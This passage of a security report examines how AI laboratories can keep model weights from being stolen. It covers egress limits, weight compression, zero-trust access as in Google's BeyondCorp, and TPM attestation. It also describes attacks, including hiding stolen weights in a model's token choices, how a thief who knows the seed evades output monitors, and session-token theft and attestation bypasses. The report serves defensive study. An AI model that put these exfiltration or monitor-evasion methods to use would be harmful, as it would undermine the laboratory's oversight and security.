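A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits it fell to 65.5%. Brown and colleagues used only a twentieth as much data for this repair, so a thief willing to train for longer might recover more. Their headline range of 16-fold to 100-fold compression goes beyond what either test showed. They support it with a 70-billion-parameter model compressed 160-fold, but they measured only how far its weights had shifted, not whether the model still worked.

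For the example laboratory, compressing the model to 1.15 bits per parameter would cut the time needed to steal it at 100 kilobits per second from 926 days to 67. The laboratory should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest copy still worth stealing. A model already stored at 4 bits per parameter has less room to shrink.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also rearranged the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker could defeat this by converting every piece to a standard form, although rebuilding a whole model this way remained difficult. Finally, they tested a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but they did not test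 it against a thief trying to remove it. The watermark could help investigators trace a stolen model, but it would not prevent the theft.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

If data can leave only through the model's answers, an attacker has to hide the stolen weights there. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. An attacker who controls the server can instead pick tokens to encode data, for instance by using the most likely token for a 0 and the second most likely for a 1, and the text will still read normally.

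Brown and colleagues modelled such a theft from a public service running a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The thief has up to 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can use up to a tenth of that text for hidden data. At those maximums, their formula estimates that stealing the weights would take about 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days after 32-fold compression. They assume the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, so compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the time falls from 188 days to less than four. They therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from the systems that send out images and speech.

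A laboratory can check the answers because the model's random choices depend on a starting number, the seed. A trusted server with the same model and seed can recompute which token the first server should have chosen. Small rounding differences between runs cause some mismatches, mostly where two tokens were almost tied, and a careful attacker can hide stolen data among these. Rinberg and colleagues calculated in 2025 that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, this hidden data could make up less than 0.5% of the information in the output. If a service's daily output equals the size of its model, the check would lengthen the theft of that model from about one day to more than 200. This assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the checking server, alter the logs or predict which answers will be checked.

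The study did not establish when a laboratory should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest policy, which is to raise an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. This policy raised false alarms in almost every run of innocent traffic and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

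Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch above a set suspicion threshold and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often innocent responses contain such a mismatch, and λ is a weight based on earlier responses. The monitor averages seven of these scores, each with a different threshold, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. Innocent traffic does not raise the score on average, so the chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs. If the mix of prompts or the serving software changes, this guarantee no longer holds and the laboratory has to recalibrate the monitor.

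The new monitor caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. A thief who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to near-ties and was harder to catch. On one model, the monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 responses, but on another it never caught a leak of 0.030. The laboratory should therefore keep the seed on a component separate from the server that runs the model. Even at 0.030 bits per token, stealing the example model uncompressed would take about 260 trillion tokens of output, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 responses.

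### Thefts that a cap does not stop

The same cap protects a small model much less. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At 100 kilobits per second, an attacker could copy it out in 13 days, or in about three days after fourfold compression. A page of notes on a new training method would take a quarter of a second, so the laboratory has to protect such secrets by enforcing strict output formats and limiting who knows them.

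A patient thief may also outlast the cap. The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, well beyond the 231 days in the table. The example laboratory would have to lower its cap to about 9 kilobits per second to make the theft take two years even at 1.15 bits per parameter. The model might be too old to be worth much by then. The researchers' 30 million tokens a day would still fit under the lower cap, provided that the agents' output stayed inside the enclave.

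Redwood Research points out that attackers who control the servers could also run their own queries on the model without taking the weights. They could train a smaller copy inside the data centre and steal that, although this would occupy many processors for a long time and someone would probably notice.

Limiting how fast data can leave over cables doesn't stop someone from carrying it out on a drive. Redwood Research proposes a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another.

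The cap is also far too low for training one model across several sites. When two sites exchange a full set of updates to the example model, each sends about a terabyte. Doing this even once a day takes 93 megabits per second in each direction, more than 900 times the cap of 100 kilobits per second. A link that fast could carry the weights out in a day.

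## How a zero-trust access decision is made

An egress cap applies the same limit to a thief and a researcher because it measures only the amount of data. A zero-trust system is designed to distinguish between them at each request. The best-documented example is Google's BeyondCorp, which controls staff access to the company's internal applications.

### Why Google stopped trusting its own network

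Google began BeyondCorp after Operation Aurora, a 2009 intrusion into its systems, according to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google traced the attack to China and said the intruders had stolen intellectual property.

Like most companies, Google had an internal network that gave connected computers access to applications outsiders could not reach. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, describe two problems with this arrangement. Attackers who cross the network's boundary can easily reach what is inside, and staff increasingly work outside it, on mobile devices and cloud services. They conclude that a company should assume its internal network is as dangerous as the public internet.

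Google put its internal applications on the internet, behind a proxy that checks every request. It also began moving office computers to an "unprivileged" network that offers little more than an internet connection. An engineer in a Google office therefore goes through the same checks as one in a coffee shop, and neither needs a VPN. The idea is older than BeyondCorp, and Rose and colleagues trace it partly to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that argued in 2004 against trusting computers based on their network location. They credit the analyst John Kindervag with the name "zero trust".

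### One request from a coffee shop

Much of the work happens before anyone makes a request. Google keeps an inventory of every device it manages. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reports that this inventory takes in about three million changes a day from more than 15 sources. Software collects some of the data, such as the operating system version and the date of the last security scan. Staff enter the rest by hand, including the name of each laptop's owner.

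A program called the Trust Inferer uses these records to assign each device to a trust tier. For a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and records that agree across all sources. A laptop that lacks minor patches drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. A laptop without a critical patch may be able to reach only the servers that can repair it, and a stolen laptop can be cut off completely.

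Each managed device also has a certificate, a cryptographic credential that identifies it in the inventory but gives no access by itself. If someone installs the certificate on another machine, the inventory software detects that the hardware details no longer match and lowers the trust tier. Google also has a database of users and groups linked to its personnel system, so an employee's groups change when they change jobs.

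Ward and Beyer follow an engineer who opens the company's code-review tool:

1. The laptop connects to the access proxy and presents its certificate.
2. The proxy has no proof of the engineer's identity yet, so it redirects the browser to the single sign-on system, which is Google's identity provider.
3. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity. The sign-on system issues a session token and sends the browser back to the proxy.
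4. The access control engine checks that the user is in the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
5. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request to the code-review server. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

The engineer logs in once, but the fourth step repeats for every later request. This is quick because the Trust Inferer has already worked out the tier. Osborn and colleagues found that changes to a device's state or to the policy typically reached the gateways in less than a second. The tier still depends on what the laptop last reported, and an attacker who controls the laptop may be able to falsify that report.

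The proxy enforces company-wide rules and leaves finer ones to each application, such as whether a particular user may change a particular record. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the proxy and the application's server authenticate each other, which confirms to the server that a request has passed the checks. The proxy also removes the user's credential before forwarding the request, so an attacker who takes over the code-review server cannot collect credentials there and use them to get back in through the proxy.

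### The parts in NIST's terms

Rose and colleagues give these parts general names, which vendors and government agencies now use.

| NIST component | What it does | Closest match in BeyondCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access | Access control engine |
| Policy administrator | Issues credentials for the session and tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection | Single sign-on system and part of the access proxy |
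| Enforcement point | Opens, monitors and closes the connection | Access proxy and other gateways |

The three components exchange instructions on a control network that staff devices cannot reach directly. No request can get through without these components, so work stops if they fail. Google therefore keeps local copies of the data that decisions depend on, and its engineers can repair the proxy without going through it.

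The policy engine reaches its decision through what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm. It has five kinds of input:

- the request itself, including the software that sent it
- the user's identity and privileges
- the state of the device compared with its inventory record
- the requirements set for the resource
- threat intelligence, such as reports of new malware

The simplest algorithm is a list of criteria, all of which the request must meet. Another computes a weighted score and grants access if

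w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

where each x is the value of one input, each w is the weight the organisation gives it, and t is the threshold for that resource. A score adapts more easily to changing circumstances, but it lets a strong input make up for a weak one. Suppose a laboratory gives identity a weight of 0.5, the device 0.3 and recent behaviour 0.2, with a threshold of 0.65. A user with full marks for identity and behaviour scores 0.7 and gets in, even on a laptop that fails every device check. Strict criteria are safer for anything that involves the weights.

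An algorithm can also compare each request with the user's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A sudden jump to more than 100 would raise an alert, even though the officer is allowed to make each request. A thief who used the officer's account to open 30 records a day would not set off this alert. In an AI laboratory, this method would probably work less well for agents than for people, because agents run at all hours and the amount of data they read can vary greatly between experiments.

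### Where to put the enforcement point

Rose and colleagues describe four ways to deploy these components. In the basic version, software on each laptop works with a gateway directly in front of each resource. This gives the most precise control, but only on devices the organisation manages. A portal needs no software on the laptop, so it suits visitors and personal devices, though the organisation can learn less about those devices and anyone who can find the portal can attack it. A sandbox runs approved applications in a sealed compartment on the user's device, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other program on the device.

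The enclave version puts one gateway at the edge of a group of resources, such as a data centre. It is useful for old systems that cannot communicate with a gateway of their own, and for groups of small services that together perform one function. It also suits a training cluster, whose machines work as a single computer, because a gateway in front of every training chip (accelerator) would slow the cluster too much.

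In the illustrative laboratory, the gateway would be at the edge of the training cluster. It would check the researcher, the laptop and the type of job, but it would have no control over the job after admitting it. The cluster behind it is what Rose and colleagues call an "implicit trust zone", like the boarding area in their airport comparison. If the gateway admits a job for cleaning training data, that job can also connect to the storage system that holds the checkpoints. Unless that system makes its own checks, the job can read the weights.

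An intruder who gets past the gateway is in much the same position as one inside a walled enclave. The intruder may be able to see the other systems behind it and choose the next target, even without permission to use them.

The laboratory can shrink the trusted area by adding separate enforcement points in front of the checkpoint storage and the job scheduler, but each one is more software to configure and patch. The accelerators working on one training run still have to share a zone with the weights they are using, however many enforcement points the laboratory adds.

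### A policy for the illustrative laboratory

Google's access rules form an ordered list, and the access control engine applies the first rule that matches a request. Cittadini and colleagues put company-wide rules at the top and rules for individual applications below them. The illustrative laboratory could order its rules the same way and base them on four device tiers. Tier 3 is for fully patched laptops, tier 2 for laptops missing minor patches, tier 1 for laptops missing critical patches, and tier 0 for lost or stolen laptops.

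| Rule | Request | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | The account is suspended or the device is in tier 0 | Refuse |
| 2 | Any | The device is in tier 1 | Redirect to the update server |
| 3 | Read code | Any of the 300 researchers, on a device in tier 2 or 3 | Allow |
| 4 | Launch a job | A researcher on that project, on a tier 3 device, who has logged in that day with a hardware security key | Allow |
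| 5 | Copy a checkpoint | One of 25 people cleared to read weights, on a tier 3 device, who has touched the security key in the past five minutes and has a second cleared person's approval; the copy must stay inside the cluster | Allow |
| 6 | Any | No earlier rule matched | Refuse |

A researcher in a hotel, working on an up-to-date laptop, asks to read some code. Rules 1 and 2 do not match her request, but rule 3 does, so the proxy connects her.

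Another researcher has a valid account and security key, but his laptop is two weeks behind on minor updates. When he tries to launch a job, rule 4 does not match because the laptop is in tier 2, so rule 6 refuses the request. He can still read code. After he installs the updates, the inventory moves the laptop to tier 3 and he can launch the job.

The third request comes from a thief whose malware is running undetected on a cleared researcher's laptop. The thief uses the researcher's session token to request a copy of a checkpoint. Her clearance and the laptop's tier both satisfy rule 5, but she has not touched her security key and no colleague has approved the copy, so rule 6 blocks the request.

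The thief can still read the code. Because the researcher logged in with her key that morning, the thief can also launch jobs on her projects. If those jobs can read the checkpoint storage, the thief can avoid rule 5 by launching a job that reads the weights and hides pieces of them in its results. Rule 5 therefore protects the weights only if the storage system also checks which job is trying to read them.

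Mistakes in the rules can also let a thief in. If an administrator added a rule above rule 5 that allowed cleared researchers to do anything, the engine would never reach the stricter conditions below it. Cittadini and colleagues warn that tests catch obvious mistakes but some logic errors still reach the live system, so engineers need to be able to reverse a change quickly.

### Giving a job its own identity

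A program has no password and cannot touch a security key, so in Google's data centres the scheduler gives each program an identity when it starts. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) explains that an engineer asks the scheduler to run a program under a named identity, and the scheduler checks that the engineer is allowed to use it. The scheduler then picks a machine and sends it a certificate and private key for the program. It replaces the certificates of all running programs about every two days, while certificates issued to staff last 20 hours.

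BeyondProd, the wider system around these certificates, also checks the code and the machine. Google says that before a program is deployed, software verifies that a second engineer reviewed its code and that Google's build system produced the program. A machine can unlock its credentials only after its start-up software has been checked.

A person's request often passes through several programs, each of which forwards a ticket that identifies the person. A storage server that receives the request checks the calling program's certificate, that program's right to call, the ticket, and the person's right to see the data. An intruder who takes over one program therefore cannot simply ask for any user's data.

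With such a system, the illustrative laboratory's checkpoint storage could accept requests from evaluation jobs and refuse those from data-cleaning jobs. This would block the thief's way around rule 5, as long as the thief could not run new code under the evaluation identity. Google's code review makes that difficult for finished products. Code review would be a much heavier burden in research, where someone may change an experiment ten times a day and a colleague would have to read every version.

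Google kept its network boundary when it built BeyondProd. It still filters internet traffic at the edge of its network and calls a perimeter "a security best practice".

### Why accelerators cannot ask permission for every message

In 2017 Google's programs were making on the order of 10 billion calls to one another per second. They kept connections open and reused them rather than authenticating from scratch for each call, because the cryptographic exchange that opens a connection takes a lot of computing.

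Training leaves even less time for checks. Accelerators constantly exchange partial results, and a delay to one can hold up the others. Many clusters use remote direct memory access, or RDMA, in which a network card writes data straight into another machine's memory without involving the operating system. On Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, a small message takes two to three millionths of a second. If a policy engine took a thousandth of a second to check each message, messages would take several hundred times longer. An ordinary software firewall cannot inspect RDMA traffic, because the traffic bypasses the part of the operating system where the firewall runs.

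The practical solution is to check a program once, when it asks to join the fast network, and then have the network hardware keep jobs apart. The accelerators in each job form a small trusted zone where data moves quickly. One of Isambard-AI's links runs at 200 gigabits per second and can carry the illustrative laboratory's whole model in 40 seconds.

### A zero-trust design for a supercomputer

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips in 1,362 machines and launched in July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. It belongs to a national programme with thousands of users from universities, government and companies, so its operators could not treat every user as trusted staff.

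Users can log in through MyAccessID, a shared service that lets organisations vouch for their own people. Anyone it does not cover uses a fallback identity provider, and administrators have a separate one. There are three levels of permissions, for researchers, project leaders and administrators. The University of Bristol also wrote software to issue certificates for SSH, the standard tool for working on a remote computer. Its *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* reports that the university has released this software as open source and that other organisations now use it.

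In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe how they separated jobs on the machine's fast network. Each program runs in a container, a sealed package with its own files and network settings, and software called Kubernetes manages the containers. When a program tries to open an RDMA connection, the network driver checks whether its container may use a particular numbered segment of the network. The driver recognises the container by an identifier that programs inside it cannot change. The network card then marks every outgoing packet with the segment number. The switch delivers packets only within that segment, and the receiving card checks the number again.

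In tests, two containers lost contact when the researchers changed the segment number on one side. They gave a third container the permission details and segment number of one of the others, but it still could not connect because it had the wrong identifier. The isolation added no meaningful delay. Small messages took about 3.1 microseconds under Kubernetes with or without it, compared with 2.2 outside Kubernetes, and large transfers still reached the full speed of the link.

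Watson and colleagues used this network for FRIDGE, a secure environment for medical records and other sensitive data. FRIDGE closely resembles NIST's enclave version. Approved researchers at an outside institution send a job to an access cluster on the supercomputer, where a proxy passes it to an isolated cluster with no public connection. The outside institution keeps control of the data, the jobs and the list of users, and Bristol supplies the computing power.

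The design still has weaknesses. Jobs that use the fast network currently run with extra privileges, which Watson and colleagues say creates a broad attack surface and undermines the isolation. An intruder who used those privileges to take over the host machine could probably change its network permissions too, since software on the host sets them. Each network card also supports only three of these isolated services at once. The researchers call their eavesdropping test preliminary, and they ran the system on a separate group of machines, so it is too early to say how it would hold up against a state attacker.

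### Measured benefits and gaps in coverage

Hardware security keys, small devices that staff use when they log in, have the clearest published benefit. An attacker can use a fake login page to capture a password or a one-time code, then enter it on the real site. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard for these keys, a security key gives cryptographic proof that the user is dealing with the genuine service, so an attacker who intercepts the key's response cannot reuse it.

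Google began requiring all employees to use the keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since then. A basic key cost $20, so two keys for each of the illustrative laboratory's 300 researchers would cost $12,000.

That is a strong result for a cheap measure, but without a count of earlier break-ins it does not show how much the keys helped. The keys are also only one part of BeyondCorp, and a walled laboratory could use them at its own terminals. They do not stop malware that waits for a genuine login and then uses the session.

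Central rules also let Google respond quickly to security flaws. When attackers could exploit a flaw in plug-ins supplied with its Chrome browser, Google added a rule that sent anyone with an out-of-date version to a page of update instructions. Cittadini and colleagues report that the rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes and that the number of vulnerable browsers fell very quickly. A laboratory could use a similar rule to cut off a vulnerable program before a patch exists. Osborn and colleagues also found that as the data in Google's inventory became more accurate, a larger share of the company's devices had the latest security patches.

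Extending these controls to a whole company is slow. Google first recorded which of each device's connections would fail under the new rules. A device became a candidate for the unprivileged network if more than 99.9% of its traffic over 30 days would have passed. If the share was above 99.99%, Google enforced the rules on the device for another 30 days before moving it. The work uncovered running services that staff believed they had shut down. Some older programs used their own protocols and needed exceptions, and Google gave each exception an owner and an expiry date. Typing errors in the inventory also locked people out of systems they were entitled to use.

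Most companies have fewer engineers to assign to this than Google. Gartner (2023), a technology research firm, predicted that only 10% of large enterprises would have a mature zero-trust programme by 2026. It also expected more than half of cyberattacks through 2026 to target areas that zero-trust controls do not cover. These forecasts do not show how much of a typical organisation the controls cover. In the illustrative laboratory, a state attacker would look for an old storage server with a forgotten exception, or for a way into the accelerator network, where programs are checked only when they join.

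## Device posture and attestation, and how attackers defeat them

The policy engine bases each decision partly on the state of the laptop, so a thief with a researcher's password also needs a laptop that passes the checks. The thief can make an unapproved machine look approved or take over an approved one.

### Three kinds of evidence about a laptop

The weakest evidence is device posture, which management software on the laptop reports to the laboratory's inventory. These reports help find researchers who have put off an update, but they are much less useful against an intruder with administrator rights, who controls both the settings and the software that reports them. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. They wrote for makers and operators of routers and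 firewalls, but laptops can use their remedy too.

A certificate is stronger evidence if a security chip holds its private key. The chip creates the key and never releases it, and the laptop proves its identity by having the chip sign a random number. Google's inventory can reveal when someone copies a certificate to a second machine, but ordinary malware cannot copy a key held in a chip. The certificate shows which laptop is connecting but not what is running on it.

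In attestation, a chip in the laptop signs a record of the software that the laptop started, and a separate computer, the verifier, compares it with the expected record. On most Windows and Linux laptops, the chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate part on the circuit board or built into the main processor.

### How TPM attestation works

A TPM contains between 8 and 24 registers, each with room for one hash, the fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers used for start-up. It can only "extend" them:

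new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the measurement is the hash of the next piece of software, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the procedure in two phases, one while the machine starts and one after it is running:

1. When the laptop is switched on, the registers reset. A small piece of trusted firmware runs first. It hashes the next piece of firmware, extends a register with the result and only then runs that firmware.
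2. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, and the boot loader does the same for the operating system's core, the kernel. Each stage also adds an entry to a log.
3. Once the laptop is running, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is a quote, which the laptop returns with the log.
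5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then repeats the chain of hashes from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed registers, and compares the log entries with reference values, usually from the software's maker. It rejects a quote that arrives too late.

Suppose an attacker has replaced the boot loader. The firmware hashes the false loader before running it, so the register records the change before the attacker's code takes control. To hide the change, that code would have to find a measurement that turns the register's current value back into the expected one. With a 256-bit hash, this would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer could make. The attacker can rewrite the log, but it will then no longer match the signed registers. Replaying a quote from before the attack also fails, because it contains the wrong nonce.

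Attestation takes work to maintain. Every firmware or operating system update changes the expected values, so the illustrative laboratory has to give the verifier the new values before its 300 laptops install the update, or the verifier will reject uncompromised machines. Programs that start later are even harder to verify because they start in a different order each time, which changes the final hash. The verifier must then check log entries one by one, and there may be thousands.

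### What a valid quote leaves open

A valid quote proves that a particular chip recorded a particular start-up sequence. If a researcher starts her laptop in the morning and malware exploits her browser at noon, the start-up registers do not change, and a quote requested that evening will still pass.

Linux can narrow this gap by measuring each program as it launches, but this misses malware that alters a program already in memory. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running memory out of their scope. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) points out that malware that knows when such a check is due can erase itself beforehand, so the device looks healthy.

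Genuine software can also contain flaws. A kernel with a flaw known only to a state attacker still produces the hash that the verifier expects.

Measured boot records the start-up sequence but does not stop anything from running. *TPMSpy* (2026) distinguishes it from verified boot, in which each stage checks the next one's digital signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. A laboratory can use both, so that verified boot blocks most altered software and measured boot gives the policy engine a record to check.

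### Stealing the session after login

The easiest attack is to leave the start-up sequence alone and wait for the user to pass every check. Browsers store session tokens in small files called cookies. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that malware can copy existing cookies, or wait for the user to log in to something new, and send the tokens to the attacker's server. The attacker then has a session that the researcher opened with her own password and security key. Cookies often last a long time, and criminals sell them in bundles, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026).

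State hackers also steal session tokens. In February 2025, North Korean hackers infected the laptop of a developer at Safe, whose software companies use to approve cryptocurrency transfers. They took the developer's active session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication. Safe required a new login every 12 hours, which still gave the hackers enough time. They altered Safe's website, and on 21 February the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion. The cost of the operation is not public, but it must have been a small fraction of the proceeds.

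The best defence ties the session to the laptop. With Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser creates a key pair at login and the website issues a short-lived cookie. To renew the cookie, the browser must prove it still holds the private key. Chrome on Windows keeps that key in the TPM, as Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. A thief who copies the cookie to another machine can use it only until it expires. The feature has been on by default for Google Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows since May 2026, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

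If the TPM is busy or the renewal server is unreachable, Chrome falls back on a long-lived cookie if the website has kept one, according to Google's developer guide *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. An attacker who steals that cookie can use it for as long as the website accepts it. DBSC also covers only browsers, so it doesn't protect the many requests that an AI laboratory's command-line tools and agents make.

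NIST has drafted broader guidance for those. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour by default and name the service that may accept them. They also recommend "proof of possession", in which the program presenting a token proves that it holds a matching key, and monitoring for tokens that turn up in unexpected places. The short lifetime matters because revoking every token that belongs to one user may be technically impossible, they write, where each service checks tokens without consulting a central record.

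An hour is still long enough to steal research secrets. In that time, a thief could copy 45 gigabytes of code and documents over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The enclave's cap of 100 kilobits per second would limit the thief to 45 megabytes, less than 0.005% of the example model.

The illustrative laboratory's proxy requires the laptop's certificate as well as the token, so an attacker with only a stolen token can't gain access if the certificate's key is stored in hardware. A stolen token is more dangerous for services outside the proxy, such as a commercial chat or document system that checks the laptop only at login. Staff also discuss their methods on these services.

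### Faking the posture report

An attacker who has a stolen password but no approved laptop can try to make another machine report the device posture that the laboratory's policy engine requires. The engine relies on a program that runs on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can alter it.

Barjole, Bertoli and Palhière (2025) found a flaw of this kind in Zscaler, a widely used zero-trust product. In *Should you trust your zero trust?*, on 8 August 2025, they described how they had bypassed its posture checks. Zscaler had patched the flaw long before, but the researchers could still exploit it at several organisations that had hired them to test their defences. They did not say what the work cost, but work of this sort is routine for a professional testing team.

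The next day, researchers from the British security company AmberWolf presented flaws in products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point at the hacking conference DEF CON. The abstract of their talk, *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (2025), argues that such products have inherited old VPN weaknesses and added new ones in the cloud. Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* reports that in seven months the team found ways to impersonate users, bypass logins and gain higher privileges on a laptop, and got access to a server holding customers' logs and login material. CISO2CISO, a security news site, says the team also defeated device posture checks.

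Forrester, a technology research firm, called the flaws significant but the phrase "total bust" overblown. That seems right, since a faulty product does not refute the principle of checking every request. But a laboratory that relies on the product is still exposed, because an attacker who can bypass the login never has to satisfy the laboratory's access rules. Seven months of research by a specialist company is also within the means of crime syndicates, RAND's OC3 attackers, and the resulting attack works against every customer who has not patched.

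Attestation is the best defense against false reports about the start-up software, because the evidence comes from a chip that the reporting program does not control. For other reports, the laboratory can look for contradictions between its sources of data, as Osborn and colleagues did at Google. For example, an outside scan may reveal an old version of a program that the laptop reported as updated. But some facts, such as whether the antivirus software is working, can come only from the laptop.

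### Working through the researcher's own laptop

An attacker who controls an approved laptop does not need to fake anything. Malware running inside the researcher's session sends requests from the approved machine, using its certificate and a token bound to its chip. The posture report may be accurate, and the attestation quote is valid because the laptop started normally.

This attack defeats much of the protection against token theft. Binding a session to a device stops an attacker from using it on another machine, but malware on the device can still use it there. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say their guidance is not a comprehensive defence against malware, compromised devices or insiders.

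Requiring a physical touch for each sensitive action slows the attack, because malware cannot press the button on a security key. Google already asks for proof of user presence more often, and issues shorter-lived credentials, on devices with access to more sensitive data. But Rule 5 in the illustrative laboratory accepts any touch in the past five minutes, so malware could wait until the researcher touched her key for a legitimate reason and then send its own request. The rule should require a new touch for each copy and tie that touch to that one request.

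Even then, the touch shows only that someone was present. In the Bybit theft, staff approved the transfer with hardware wallets, small devices that sign a transaction only after a person confirms it. Safe's website, which the hackers had altered, showed staff a routine transfer but sent the wallets an instruction that gave the hackers control of the funds. Several people approved it, so requiring more than one approval did not help.

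A better design shows each request to copy a checkpoint on a separate device with its own screen. Before approving, the researcher reads which checkpoint would be copied and where, and the device signs exactly those details. The second cleared person reads the same details on a different device. An attacker who controlled the first researcher's laptop could still make a request, but could not change what either person saw.

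The laboratory relies on monitoring the laptop while it runs to protect everything that does not need a touch. Monitoring software can detect an unfamiliar program reading the browser's memory, or a sudden rise in the number of files a researcher opens. But malware that takes over the kernel can hide from software on the same machine, and an attacker can read files at the researcher's normal pace. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days to discover an espionage intrusion, so this might go on for months. Until someone detects the intrusion, the attacker can read any code the researcher can read and query the model as her.

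### Passing the challenge to a healthy machine

A fresh nonce does not prevent relay attacks on attestation. An attacker's machine can receive the verifier's challenge, forward it to a healthy machine, and return that machine's signed quote. The signature is genuine and the nonce is correct, but the quote describes a different computer. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) credits Parno and colleagues with first pointing out this problem, which researchers call the cuckoo attack.

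In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of this attack on AI hardware. Nvidia's accelerators can produce an attestation that they are running in a protected mode. The researchers took an attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Their unprotected chatbot interface then passed the check, so a customer would have sent private data to a machine whose owner could read it. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. The experiment also required forging the main processor's attestation, which took a separate attack on the server's memory.

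The usual defence is to tie the quote to the connection. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a procedure in which the manufacturer gives each device two certificates with the same serial number, one for the key that secures the connection and one for the key that signs quotes. If the serial numbers differ, the quote may come from another machine. A compromised device therefore has to use its own TPM, which has recorded that device's start-up. *SGXIO* (2017) takes a similar approach, in which the verifier stores the key of one particular TPM in advance. The illustrative laboratory could do this for all 300 laptops when it issues them.

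This works only if the laboratory grants access over the same connection it has checked. If a laptop proves its health to one server and receives a token that works from anywhere, an attacker can pass the check with a healthy machine and use the token on another. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol that ties the evidence to the client program as well as the machine, because malware may replace the program after the machine has started correctly.

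### Getting underneath the measurements

Every TPM attestation relies on a first measurement, made by code in the laptop's firmware, that nothing else has checked. *BootKeeper* (2019) explains that if an attacker modifies this code so that its own measurement hides the change, the whole chain of trust may fail.

In 2013, Butterworth and colleagues altered 51 bytes of a Dell laptop's firmware so that it gave the TPM the measurements of a clean machine. The TPM signed them as usual, producing a quote with a valid signature but false measurements. The change could also survive an attempt to reinstall the firmware. The experiment took expert knowledge of one model of laptop but no expensive equipment. The attackers who altered the read-only memory of Cisco firewalls showed in 2025 that states have this kind of expertise.

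Resetting the TPM achieves the same result without changing the firmware. Fedorkow and colleagues say there must be no way to reset the registers without starting again from the trusted code. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) describes attacks that broke this rule on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop computer, each with a separate TPM chip. The researchers started each machine from their own software, reset the chip while the computer kept running, and gave it the measurements a normal Windows start would produce. The chip then released the key to the encrypted disk. Each attack took less than 10 minutes of physical access and at most $5 worth of cables.

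Werling and colleagues tested disk encryption, not remote attestation, but both use the same registers, and Bernhard Kauer, who found the original weakness in 2004, said it broke both. For existing computers, Werling's team mainly recommends requiring a PIN before the disk unlocks. That protects a stolen laptop's files, but it would not by itself stop an attacker who controls a running machine from requesting a quote for false measurements.

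For new computers they recommend a TPM inside the main processor, where the connections are harder for an attacker to reach. This is probably the better choice for the laboratory, although other researchers have broken AMD's built-in version by disturbing the processor's voltage. Verified boot helps against altered firmware if the processor itself checks the first stage with a key that nobody can change. Defenders can also watch the firmware directly. *TPMSpy* traces what a machine sends to its TPM, and *Peacock* (2026) monitors start-up firmware while it runs.

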